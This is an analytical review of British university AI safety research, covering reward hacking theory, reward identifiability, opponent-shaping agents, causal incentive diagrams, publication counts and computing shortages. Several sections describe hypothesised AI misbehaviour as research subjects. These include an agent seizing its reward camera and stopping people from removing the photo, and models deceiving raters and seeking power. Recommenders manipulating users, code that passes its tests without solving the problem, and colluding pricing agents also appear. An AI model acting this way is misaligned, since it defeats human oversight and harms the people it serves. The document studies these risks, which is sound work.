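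$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde J}{\tilde\sigma} \cdot \frac{R - J}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

Here $J$ and $\tilde J$ are the average true and proxy rewards under the base policy, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ measure how much the rewards vary. Hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive normally.

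Whether hacking has occurred now depends on the starting policy. In the example with three policies, suppose that proxy X meets the correlation requirement and training settles on B. If the designer started with A, the true return has risen from 1 to 2, and no hacking has occurred. If the designer started with C, the true return has fallen from 3 to 2, which counts as hacking. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, proxy X has the same status in both cases.

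The new definition also leads to a remedy, penalising the agent for moving too far from the base policy. Developers who train chatbots on human ratings already do something similar by penalising changes in the probabilities of the model's words. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising changes in how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there, with an especially large penalty for things the base policy rarely did. They proved that a strong enough penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. In their experiments, which included traffic control, managing a pandemic and regulating blood glucose, this method worked better than penalising changes in the choice of action.

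Developers can't measure the correlation directly because they don't have the true reward. They usually train a reward model on human judgments and check its error on new examples. A later paper on Krueger's Mila publication list proves that a low enough error rules out a very bad policy. It also proves that, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic datasets where the reward model passes the check but the policy trained with it still does badly. Similar problems remain when developers add a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

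## Who else worked on alignment, and what did the existential-risk centres add?

Outside Krueger's lab, most alignment research in British departments came from Oxford, usually from doctoral students whose supervisors specialised in something else. Several of these students also had ties to FHI, DeepMind or OpenAI, which makes it harder to say which institution should be credited with their work.

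### What can data reveal about a reward?

A reward model can pass its checks and still be wrong, partly because different rewards can fit the same data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much of a reward a designer could recover from unlimited data, whether the data came from watching an expert or from asking people to compare examples of behaviour. Joar Skalse, who also led the work on the reward hacking theorem, was in Oxford's computer science department with Alessandro Abate, a specialist in formal verification.

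Suppose a robot can collect a parcel and then deliver it or throw it away, and that each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. One possible reward pays on delivery. Another pays on collection and fines the robot for throwing the parcel away:

| Step or route | Pay on delivery | Pay on collection |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | 0 | 9 |
| Deliver | 10 | 0 |
| Throw away | 0 | −10 |
| Total for collecting, then delivering | 9 | 9 |
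| Total for collecting, then throwing away | 0 | 0 |
| Total for doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

Every complete route has the same total under both rewards. An expert would therefore behave the same way under either, and a person comparing complete routes would give the same answers, so neither kind of data can separate them. The general recipe for such pairs, called potential shaping, dates from 1999:

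$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after action $a$, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\Phi$ assigns a number to each situation. In the example, $\Phi$ is 10 while the robot holds the parcel and 0 otherwise.

Comparing fragments of routes separates the two rewards. If the reward comes on delivery, collecting the parcel is worth no more than doing nothing, but if it comes on collection, collecting the parcel is worth 9 more. Skalse and colleagues proved that enough comparisons of fragments would determine the reward for every step that can happen. This works only if people sometimes make mistakes, because someone who never did would reveal which option was better but not by how much. In the usual model, a person picks an option worth 1 more about 73% of the time and an option worth 3 more about 95% of the time, so the error rate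 shows how large the gap is.

The parcel ambiguity is harmless, because both rewards lead to the same best policy. Ambiguity is more serious when an action can have several outcomes, because behaviour reveals only the average reward over them. If a door opens half the time, a reward of 10 when it opens and 0 when it sticks has the same average as a reward of 0 when it opens and 10 when it sticks. In a building where every door opens, trying one is worth 10 under the first reward and nothing under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward learned from behaviour alone can take almost any value wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. Comparing routes would help, because a route shows whether the door opened.

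All of this assumes that the designer knows how people make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that people's behaviour alone is not enough to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it. For example, someone who loses at chess may have tried to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose.

### Agents that allow for each other's learning

Even when each agent has the right reward, several agents learning together can produce a bad result. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other −3.

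Ordinary learning agents treat the other player as fixed. Defecting gains exactly one point whatever the other player does, so both learn to defect. An agent using the new method, LOLA, predicts how the other will learn from the current games, and chooses its own policy with that in mind:

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2), \qquad \text{agent 1 improves } V_1(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$$

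Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the settings of the two policies, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the agents' expected total rewards, and $\eta$ is the size of the other agent's learning step. The direction of that step depends on $\theta_1$, so agent 1 can look for changes to its own behaviour that usefully influence what the other agent learns.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 cannot teach the other agent to cooperate, because defecting always earns one point more. In the repeated game, an agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. If one agent begins to punish defection, the other scores more by cooperating, so its next update moves towards cooperation.

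Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) 81.0% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round. Ordinary learners averaged −1.98, close to the score for constant defection. Foerster and colleagues give a tit-for-tat figure of 20.8% for the ordinary learners, which seems too high, because the average would have been about −1.8 if a fifth of the pairs had played that way. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sample games, LOLA's figures fell to 66.4% and −1.17.

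A separate test mixed the types of learner:

| Pair | Average score per round |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 each |
| LOLA against an ordinary learner | LOLA −1.28, ordinary −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 each |
| LOLA against an agent that expects LOLA | LOLA −1.14, other −1.17 |

An agent scores higher by switching to LOLA, whichever of the first two types the other player is, but trying to exploit a LOLA agent with a more elaborate version of the method leaves both worse off. In a harder game, agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and an agent lost two points whenever the other took a coin of its colour. Ordinary learners took coins indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. The agents in that test could read each other's network weights, which a real rival would hide. When they had to infer the other's policy from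 its moves, the share fell to about 60%.

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent tries to shape the other without expecting to be shaped itself. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA tries to remove this inconsistency, and another successor, Stable Opponent Shaping, blends LOLA with a method that has better guarantees of converging.

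Foerster and colleagues warned of "disastrous outcomes" if future artificial agents in human society could not learn to reciprocate. But cooperation between agents is different from alignment with people. For example, two shops' pricing agents might learn to cooperate by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense.

### Would an advanced agent take over its own reward?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that an advanced agent would probably interfere with its reward signal. Cohen was an FHI scholar studying for a doctorate in engineering under Osborne. Hutter worked at DeepMind and the Australian National University.

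The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that is meant to make people happy and gets reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent's experience fits that goal, but it also fits the hypothesis that reward comes from whatever the camera sees. As long as the camera works normally, no observation can rule out the second hypothesis. The agent can test it by gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the camera. If the reward arrives, the agent has reason to keep the photograph there and stop anyone from removing it. It could always use more energy and materials to make the camera safer, so it would eventually compete with people for the resources they need to live.

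The argument has six assumptions. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated how likely each was to fail for at least a given share of very advanced agents, if their developers were not trying to avoid the problem. He deliberately chose optimistic figures:

| Assumption | Share of agents | Chance it fails for at least that share |
|---|---|---|
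| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | 5% | 10% |
| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on the result | 40% | 40% |
| 3. It has no strong built-in bias against the idea that reward is just a physical signal | 35% | 25% |
| 4. Testing that idea is possible and cheap | 30% | 30% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it | 10% | 15% |
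| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | 1% | 5% |

By these estimates, Assumption 2 is the weakest. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 a day from real smiles and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%. Testing the hypothesis with the photograph for a day risks losing 0.5. If the hypothesis is true, the agent gains an extra 0.5 every day afterwards, or about 500 over 1,000 days. At a probability of 1%, the expected gain is 5, so a rational agent runs the test. If it plans only ten days ahead, the expected gain is 0.05 and the test isn't worth the risk, which is why Cohen and his co-authors discuss short planning horizons as a remedy.

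An agent can break Assumption 2 even with a long horizon. Cohen designed a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result among the hypotheses it considers plausible. The photograph might earn nothing, so this agent leaves the camera alone. Developers may also break the assumption by accident. When they penalise a model for straying from human-like behaviour, as chatbot developers do, an act that people almost never perform stays unlikely even if it would earn a large reward. Cohen accepts this but expects the penalty to become much less useful once AI systems generally outperform people. Developers could still keep the penalty and accept a less capable system, so the argument is stronger as a warning against one type of design than as a prediction about all advanced AI.

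Critics also object that agents trained with reward need not pursue reward. The CoinRun agent in Krueger's study supports them, since it learned to run to the right. Cohen replies by imagining an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence about what counts as success and work out where the reward comes from. This reply is convincing for an agent that sees rewards and keeps learning while in use, but less so for a model whose training has ended. Cohen agrees that such a model can't run the experiment, though he expects developers to want agents that keep learning.

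In the essay, Cohen concludes that the risk of an existential catastrophe is at least 39%. He bases this figure on the sum of his estimates for several routes to survival, such as a 20% chance that governments successfully enforce a ban. Those estimates are guesses, and the 39% figure deserves much less weight than the argument about the camera.

### Drawing an agent's incentives

Cohen's argument concerns what an agent gains by controlling one thing, its reward signal. DeepMind had already begun to develop a general test for such incentives. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, represented an agent's situation as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, improved the method with Ryan Carey of Oxford. In their main example, a recommender system picks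 posts to get clicks, and its designers don't want it to manipulate the user:

$$\text{posts} \to \text{opinion} \to \text{clicks}, \qquad \text{posts} \to \text{clicks}$$

The system may have an incentive to control the user's opinion if a path of arrows runs from its decision through the opinion to its objective. Such a path exists here. Whether the incentive is real depends on the numbers, which might look like this, assuming that political posts polarise the user:

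| Post shown | Clicks if user is moderate | Clicks if user is polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 30% | 60% |
| Apolitical | 40% | 20% |

A political post gets clicks 60% of the time, because the user has become polarised, and an apolitical post gets them 40% of the time. The system therefore shows political posts. To find out why, keep the political post but give the user the opinion that an apolitical post would have produced. Clicks fall from 60% to 30%, so the system is profiting from its effect on the user's opinion. In symbols, an incentive exists if, for some alternative post $d$,

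$$\mathbb{E}[U_{O_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

where $U$ is clicks and $O_d$ is the opinion the user would have had after seeing $d$.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that the earlier version of the test wrongly flagged events the agent could not bring about. For example, the recommender would benefit if the user had been polarised from the start, but no arrow runs from its posts to the user's original opinion, so the new test leaves that opinion out.

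The same diagrams can reveal discrimination. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades. An applicant's race affects which school they attend, and the school affects their grades, so a predictor given the school may respond indirectly to race. Withholding the school removes the incentive to do so.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by Sebastian Farquhar, Carey and Tom Everitt, turns the analysis into a training method. The recommender gets credit only for clicks that do not depend on its having changed the user's opinion. In the example, a political post would then score 30% and an apolitical one 40%, so the system would show the apolitical post. It might still change opinions by accident, but training would no longer reward it for doing so. The method is difficult to apply because somebody has to estimate what the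 user's opinion would otherwise have been.

Lewis Hammond and others at Oxford worked with Everitt on diagrams for several agents in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021). All these methods need a correct diagram. The absence of a path rules out an incentive only in the situation the diagram shows, so a missing arrow can make a dangerous system look safe. The methods also describe the best policy for a stated objective, but a trained network may have learned to pursue something else.

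### Animal-AI and the Leverhulme Centre

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in Cambridge with partners at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley, had a broader purpose than FHI or CSER. The Oxford Martin School announced the centre's funding in *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*. The centre's planned staff included philosophers, social scientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Murray Shanahan, who also joined DeepMind, led the Imperial branch and worked on the centre's research into kinds of intelligence. Adrian Weller of Cambridge's engineering department directed its work on trust, which overlapped with his research on explanation.

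Its best-known technical project, Animal-AI, adapted experiments on animals to test AI agents. An agent moves around a simulated arena looking for food. In a test of object permanence, the food rolls behind a wall and the agent has to remember that it still exists. In a test of spatial elimination, the agent can see that the food isn't in the open and has to work out that it is behind the only barrier. For a 2019 competition, the organisers kept the tests secret so entrants could not train on them.

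Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later compared 30 agents, including the two best from the competition, with 52 children aged 6 to 10. The agents navigated about as well as the children on simple tasks. They did significantly worse on object permanence, spatial elimination and finding a way round obstacles, and both groups did badly at using tools. The agents were small systems trained for this arena, so the results are weak evidence about later general-purpose models. Animal-AI is closer to capability testing than to alignment, but its hidden tests addressed the problem of telling a general ability from a habit that happened to work in training, which also concerns safety researchers.

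### Who supplied what?

The Future of Life Institute, an American charity, ran a large grant programme for AI safety in 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists three grants to researchers in British departments:

| Recipient | University | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Wooldridge | Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |
| Adrian Weller | Cambridge | AI agents that police themselves | $50,000 |
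| Ramana Kumar | Cambridge | Formal verification of reflective reasoning | $36,750 |

These grants total $211,750, or 3% of the $7.1 million awarded, and only the two Cambridge projects, worth $86,750, were clearly technical. In the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the summary that matches Kumar's subject describes toy agents that reason about changing their own code. An agent might try to prove that its improved successor will act safely. But Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent and sufficiently powerful proof system can prove its own consistency, so it is hard for the agent to trust proofs from a successor that reasons as it does.

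Two grants to FHI staff totalled about eight times what the three department researchers received. Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, received $1.5 million for a research centre, and Owain Evans, an FHI researcher listed under the University of Oxford, received $227,212 for work on inferring human values. But much of the money was for non-technical work. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the centre grant, which FHI shared with CSER, as money for "policy and technical research". The abstract that CSER published in *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) mentions long-term impacts, strategy and policy, but no technical methods.

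FHI therefore contributed to technical alignment mainly indirectly, by giving people time to study questions that few computer science departments were asking, such as whether an advanced agent would tamper with its reward. It also supported students, which mattered most to those from abroad because they had fewer sources of doctoral funding. FHI belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty, so a student who wanted a doctorate in engineering or computer science needed another department to admit, supervise and examine them. The university's account of the reward-intervention paper describes Cohen as an engineering student and does not mention FHI. CSER contributed much less technical work than FHI.

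Public money also paid for some of this research. Hammond had a studentship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of British engineering and computer science. *Path-Specific Objectives* acknowledges support from DeepMind, an EPSRC doctoral training centre in cyber security, the Leverhulme Centre and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that also supported Krueger's work.

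Oxford departments deserve more credit for training the researchers than for inventing the methods. They supplied some of the methods, such as Abate's formal analysis and Wooldridge's game theory, but the causal diagrams came from DeepMind, and Cohen used the theory of idealised agents that Hutter had spent two decades on.

Oxford researchers led most of these papers, which therefore count as university work anyway, and the joint label makes a difference to only one:

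| Paper | Lead researcher | Counts without the joint label? |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues on learning rewards | Oxford, also FHI | Yes |
| Foerster and colleagues on LOLA | Oxford, working at OpenAI | Yes |
| Cohen and colleagues on reward intervention | Oxford, also FHI | Yes |
| *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* | Oxford | Yes |
| *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* | Oxford | Yes |
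| Everitt and colleagues on incentives (2021) | DeepMind | No |

LOLA is a generous inclusion, because Foerster did the work at OpenAI and shared first authorship with Richard Chen, who was employed there. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) does not count, even though it is labelled as alignment work. Its lead author, Richard Ngo, worked at OpenAI, and Mindermann, by then a doctoral student in Gal's group at Oxford, was the third author. The paper argues that systems trained much like today's could learn to deceive the people who rate them, acquire goals their designers did not intend, and seek power to pursue those goals. It presented these arguments in terms familiar to machine learning researchers, but an Oxford student's share in it is modest evidence of what the department contributed.

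## How much of this work mattered for frontier AI?

Skalse, Cohen and Krueger were writing about advanced AI from the start. Most other British safety researchers weren't, so whether their work mattered for frontier AI depends on how it was later used. Publication counts measure how much safety research a country published but not whether it was useful, and specialists disagree about that. A later citation shows that somebody knew about a result, but running the method on a frontier model is better evidence that it mattered.

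### A broad count and a narrow one

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University defines safety research very broadly, as work on getting AI systems to do what they are meant to do in real conditions, with few harmful side effects. It includes robustness, explanation, verification, bias and alignment, but not most privacy research or papers that only make a system more accurate. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and used it to develop a classifier, which then sorted every English-language AI article in ETO's database.

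ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives a total of about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that time but was still only about 2% of AI research. The newer figures in ETO's *AI safety* cover 2019 to 2024. Top-cited articles are the tenth of each year's articles with the most citations:

| Country | Articles | Share of world total | Growth | Top-cited articles | Share of top-cited |
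|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% |

Britain ranks fourth in number of articles and third in top-cited articles. About 13% of its articles were top-cited, compared with 10% of Germany's. These figures include two years after 2022, when interest in language models was rising fast.

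No British university is in ETO's latest top ten, either for all articles or for top-cited ones. Oxford was in the top-cited list a year earlier, but its disappearance may not mean much, because ETO's data or methods must have changed. The earlier percentages imply about 13,500 articles with American authors, but the newer total is 11,829, even though it covers a period one year later and the field was growing.

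Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* uses a much narrower definition. It includes only papers motivated by concern about transformative AI (TAI), meaning systems powerful enough to change society as a whole. It leaves out papers that researchers would probably have written without that concern, which excludes most work on adversarial examples and driverless cars.

Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical safety papers from 2019 and 82 from 2020 worldwide. Most came from 17 organisations with a declared interest in advanced AI, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Everyone else, including every ordinary British university department, accounted for 19 papers in 2019 and 32 in 2020, though the search was less thorough outside the 17. Four of the 17 were at Oxford or Cambridge: FHI, CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and Oxford's Global Priorities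 Institute. If an author belonged to both FHI and an Oxford department, Riedel and Deibel credited the paper to FHI.

Britain looks like a substantial producer of safety research in the broad count, but in the narrow one its university departments contribute very little compared with DeepMind and the specialist centres. The difference comes partly from what the departments were good at. Imperial's verification tools easily fit ETO's broad definition. Riedel and Deibel also list verification as a safety topic, but their narrower count considers motive, and the tools don't qualify because Imperial's researchers developed them with aircraft and other autonomous systems in mind. The narrow count also stops in 2020, so it misses the work of Krueger's lab, which opened in 2021.

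Riedel and Deibel didn't require a paper to mention transformative AI, but they still had to judge its authors' motives, which is hard to do from outside. A commenter on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* objected that this probably favours organisations known for safety work, because readers guess the motive from the organisation's reputation. On that view, a verification paper from CHAI might be included when a similar one from Oxford's computer science department would not. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, question the wider assumption that safety research is necessarily about existential threats.

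### Does adjacent work add up?

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that people who worried about advanced AI were overlooking most of the help they were getting. Academia is enormous, so even if only a sliver of its AI research is relevant, the sliver could match everything the dedicated organisations do. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and wrote the relevant share of their work as

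$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

Here $C$ is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and $S$ is the share that makes present systems safer. $CS$ is the fraction of capabilities research that also makes present systems safer, and $SL$ is the fraction of present safety research that also helps with very advanced AI.

Nobody knows these values, so the following ones are only an illustration. Take 90,000 researchers, with $C$ at 80%, $CS$ at 5% and $SL$ at 10%, and set $S$ at 2% to match ETO's figure. Then

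$$SR = (0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.1) + (0.02 \times 0.1) = 0.006$$

which is equivalent to 540 researchers. Leech then applied a discount of 80%, on the assumption that adjacent work is a fifth as useful as work aimed at the problem. This leaves the equivalent of 108 dedicated researchers. For comparison, he cited a review of the dedicated field's output in 2019 that covered about 110 researchers, so with these inputs the two groups contribute about equally. Two-thirds of the academic contribution comes from capabilities research that happens to help with safety, which is probably the hardest part to estimate.

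Leech's model also leaves out some of academia's advantages, such as experienced supervisors, influence on governments and large numbers of students. He was highly confident that academia's contribution was notable, but had low confidence in his numbers.

The main reply in the comments came from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. He thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would rarely solve its core problems. He guessed that dedicated researchers were producing about 70% of the value. Another commenter, Vojta Kovařík, was unsure how much usefulness a researcher loses by not having the risks of advanced AI in mind. It might be only 10%, he wrote, but 98% wouldn't greatly surprise him. These are the results for the same 540 researchers:

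| Discount | Source | Equivalent dedicated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Kovařík's mildest figure | 486 |
| 80% | Leech | 108 |
| 91% | Implied by Shlegeris's 70%, if there are 110 dedicated researchers | 47 |
| 98% | Kovařík's harshest figure | 11 |

The answer varies by a factor of more than forty depending only on the discount. The dedicated field was also growing, so adjacent work would have needed to grow nearly as fast to keep its share. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) puts the dedicated field at about 300 full-time technical researchers in September 2022.

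Leech's own examples give some support to the harsher discounts. He listed nine useful things from academia over about two decades, then named two products of a single year's dedicated research that he considered more significant. One was the idea that a trained system can acquire a goal of its own, which Krueger's lab and its collaborators later demonstrated in simple games. Shlegeris pointed out that this sat badly with Leech's claim about relative productivity. (At least two of the nine had British roots. Michael Wooldridge's game theory was one, and the other was empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings that came from the University of Hertfordshire.)

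Another weakness of the formula is that it adds everything together. A commenter noted that some parts of safety can substitute for one another and others can't. If an advanced system has to be both robust and aligned, more papers on robustness don't fill a gap in alignment. This matters for Britain because its departments had many people working on robustness and verification and very few on alignment. Another commenter noted that verification is limited in a similar way because it needs specifications, and nobody has written one for "doesn't manipulate us".

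In 2021, Gleave wrote for the Long-Term Future Fund that only CHAI had a critical mass of academic safety researchers, though he mentioned a handful of other labs at an early stage. His judgement concerned dedicated safety research, so it is compatible with Leech's argument. Gleave knew the field well, but he was not a neutral judge, since he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, where CHAI is based. In the same round, the fund gave $250,000 to a student who hoped to work on robustness and distribution shift under Michael Osborne, Cohen's supervisor at Oxford. Gleave's main concern was that the student might end up on topics with no effect on the long-term future, so even a funder willing to support adjacent subjects was unsure of their relevance.

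### Who cited the results, and who used them?

Three documents from 2025 help show which British results reached people working on advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report* is an expert review written for governments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out how a developer might argue that a model trained through debate is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is Google DeepMind's research plan for advanced AI.

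In the table, "not established" marks a gap in the evidence, and someone may well have cited or used the result without leaving a public trace:

| Result | University | Grade of relevance | Cited by developers or evaluators | Method used on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of reward hacking | Oxford, Cambridge | Aimed at advanced AI | *International AI Safety Report*; *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* | Not established |
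| Goal misgeneralisation | Cambridge | Aimed at advanced AI | *International AI Safety Report* | Not established |
| Semantic entropy | Oxford | Adjacent, later used | Not established | Yes, on GPT-4's answers, by Oxford researchers in 2024 |
| Saliency maps | Oxford | No known use | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Not established |
| Explanations in words | Oxford, UCL | No known use | Only a later paper by one of the researchers | Not established |
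| Monte Carlo dropout | Cambridge | No known use | Not established | Not established |
| Branch and bound for verification | Oxford | No known use | Not established | Not established |
| Sponge examples | Cambridge | No known use | Not established | Not established |
| Poisoned training data | Imperial | No known use | Not established | Not established |

Semantic entropy is the only one of the nine with a clear use on a frontier model, in a test run by members of the group that invented it. The test shows that the method could be applied to such a model, but not that OpenAI or any other developer relies on it.

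DeepMind's plan cites the 2013 paper on saliency maps, but it also cites GradCAM, integrated gradients and several similar techniques, so the citation looks like credit to a family of methods rather than to this paper in particular. The plan doesn't cite the paper on sponge examples or the one that defined reward hacking.

Reward hacking has become a practical concern for developers, who look for cases such as a model writing code that passes its tests without solving the problem. They can find those cases without the formal definition, and researchers were using the term years before Skalse and his colleagues formally defined it. The theorem may have affected how some people think about proxy rewards, but citations would be a poor measure of that influence.

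OpenAI used TruthfulQA to evaluate GPT-4 and reported the results in 2023. The benchmark is a set of questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites it. But TruthfulQA came from researchers at FHI and OpenAI, so it doesn't count as the departments' work.

The departments' researchers appear in these documents more often than their older results do. DeepMind's plan cites a 2023 paper by Yarin Gal, Sören Mindermann and others on detecting when language models lie. It also cites a 2024 paper by Tim Rocktäschel, Jakob Foerster and others on generating attacks automatically, and another from that year by Oana-Maria Camburu and others on whether models' explanations are faithful. The 2026 international report cites work led by Lewis Hammond on the risks of many AI agents interacting, as well as Wooldridge's 2009 textbook on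 multi-agent systems.

Most of that work is about language models, which its authors took up after years of research on uncertainty, explanation or learning agents. The earlier research may therefore have mattered partly because it trained the researchers. There is no good way to measure this, because they might have learned as much by working on something else.

### Berkeley and DeepMind by the same measures

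A British university outside ETO's top ten can have had no more articles than the organisation in tenth place, which gives an upper limit for each of them:

| Measure | Any one British university | Berkeley | Google or DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety articles, 2019–2024 | 326 at most | 412 | 363 (Google) |
| Top-cited articles, 2019–2024 | 73 at most | 87 | 119 (Google) |
| Work motivated by advanced AI, 2016–2020 | No ordinary department tracked | CHAI, one of the four largest technical contributors | DeepMind, one of the four largest technical contributors |

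Oxford could be fairly close behind Berkeley by the broad count. The gap is much larger in work aimed at advanced AI, where Berkeley had a centre inside a leading computer science community, while British departments had scattered students until Krueger arrived. ETO's top tens don't list DeepMind separately, so the Google figures don't show how much DeepMind's safety team produced.

DeepMind published its own paper on goal misgeneralisation in 2022, a few months after the conference version of the one by Langosco and colleagues. All three of the 2025 documents cite DeepMind's paper, but one of them is DeepMind's own plan, so only the other two are independent evidence.

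DeepMind's plan also cites two Berkeley papers, from 2019 and 2020, on learning what people want from their behaviour. Rohin Shah led both as a student at Berkeley, then moved to DeepMind and led its goal misgeneralisation paper. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, a co-author on the 2020 paper, went to Cambridge to join Krueger.

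## How far did a shortage of computing power limit the work?

GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, were scarce in British universities. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) found that researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 A100s, Nvidia's leading model from 2020 to 2022. Zoubin Ghahramani led the review while he was both a Cambridge professor and a vice president at Google. By its figures, Italy's Leonardo supercomputer had 14,000 A100s and America's Perlmutter had 6,000. Both served all the sciences, whereas Meta used 21,400 in 2022 for AI alone.

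The exact count behind "fewer than 1,000" is 984. Nearly half of these (456) were in Tursa, which serves particle physicists and astrophysicists, according to the *DiRAC* page of EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. The review seems to have missed the 90 A100s in Sulis, at Warwick, and the 48 in Young, a machine for materials research, which are listed in EPSRC's *Service Specification* (2022). Leaving out Tursa and Young and adding Sulis gives 618 A100s for AI researchers, who shared them with other fields. They also had 504 V100s, the previous model, in the JADE 2 machine.

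The review put Britain's share of world computing capacity at 1.3% in November 2022. This figure is a poor guide to AI because it covers every kind of supercomputer, and Britain's most powerful public one, ARCHER2, ran on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. How full the GPU machines were is a better guide. Baskerville, at Birmingham, averaged 82% use in 2022, and anything over 80% is close to the practical maximum. Cambridge's CSD3 had allocated all its time six months ahead. These figures came from the machines' directors, who stood to gain from new investment, but they may also understate demand. DSIT, the government's science department, reports in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) that some researchers responded to full machines by limiting their ambitions.

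### The shared machines

University groups mostly used these machines, where a GPU-hour means one GPU running for one hour:

| Machine | GPUs | Access |
|---|---|---|
| JADE 2, Daresbury | 504 V100s | 20 universities; 20% of the time went to the Hartree Centre, which could sell it to companies |
| CSD3, Cambridge | 320 A100s | Free allowance for Cambridge groups, plus paid time |
| Baskerville, Birmingham | 208 A100s | Up to 40% through a national call, usually for six months |
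| Sulis, Warwick | 90 A100s | 25% through the same call; typical requests were 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours |

JADE 2 was built for machine learning and was reportedly Britain's largest AI supercomputer (insideHPC, *Oxford, Atos in Deal for Nvidia 63-Node DGX System*, 2020). Armour (2023), in *JADE Day 2023*, reported over 500 active users and over 3 million GPU-hours a year. An even split would give each user about 6,000 GPU-hours, or two-thirds of a GPU running all year. Users could exceed that share for a short time, but the design didn't suit very large jobs. Each server held eight GPUs, and EPSRC's guide to the first JADE recommended jobs that fit inside one server, because the network was not meant for heavy traffic between servers.

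Cambridge's machine was newer, but the free allowance was small. In October 2022 each group leader could use 3,000 GPU-hours a quarter at low priority, according to the *High performance computing* page of Cambridge's Institute of Astronomy. That was enough for a whole group to share about 1.4 A100s running non-stop. Under the current limits in the University of Cambridge's *Ampere GPU Nodes*, a free user can run 32 GPUs at once, which would use up that quarterly allowance in four days. EPSRC's 2022 call offered researchers elsewhere time on CSD3's P100s, which were two generations older than the A100.

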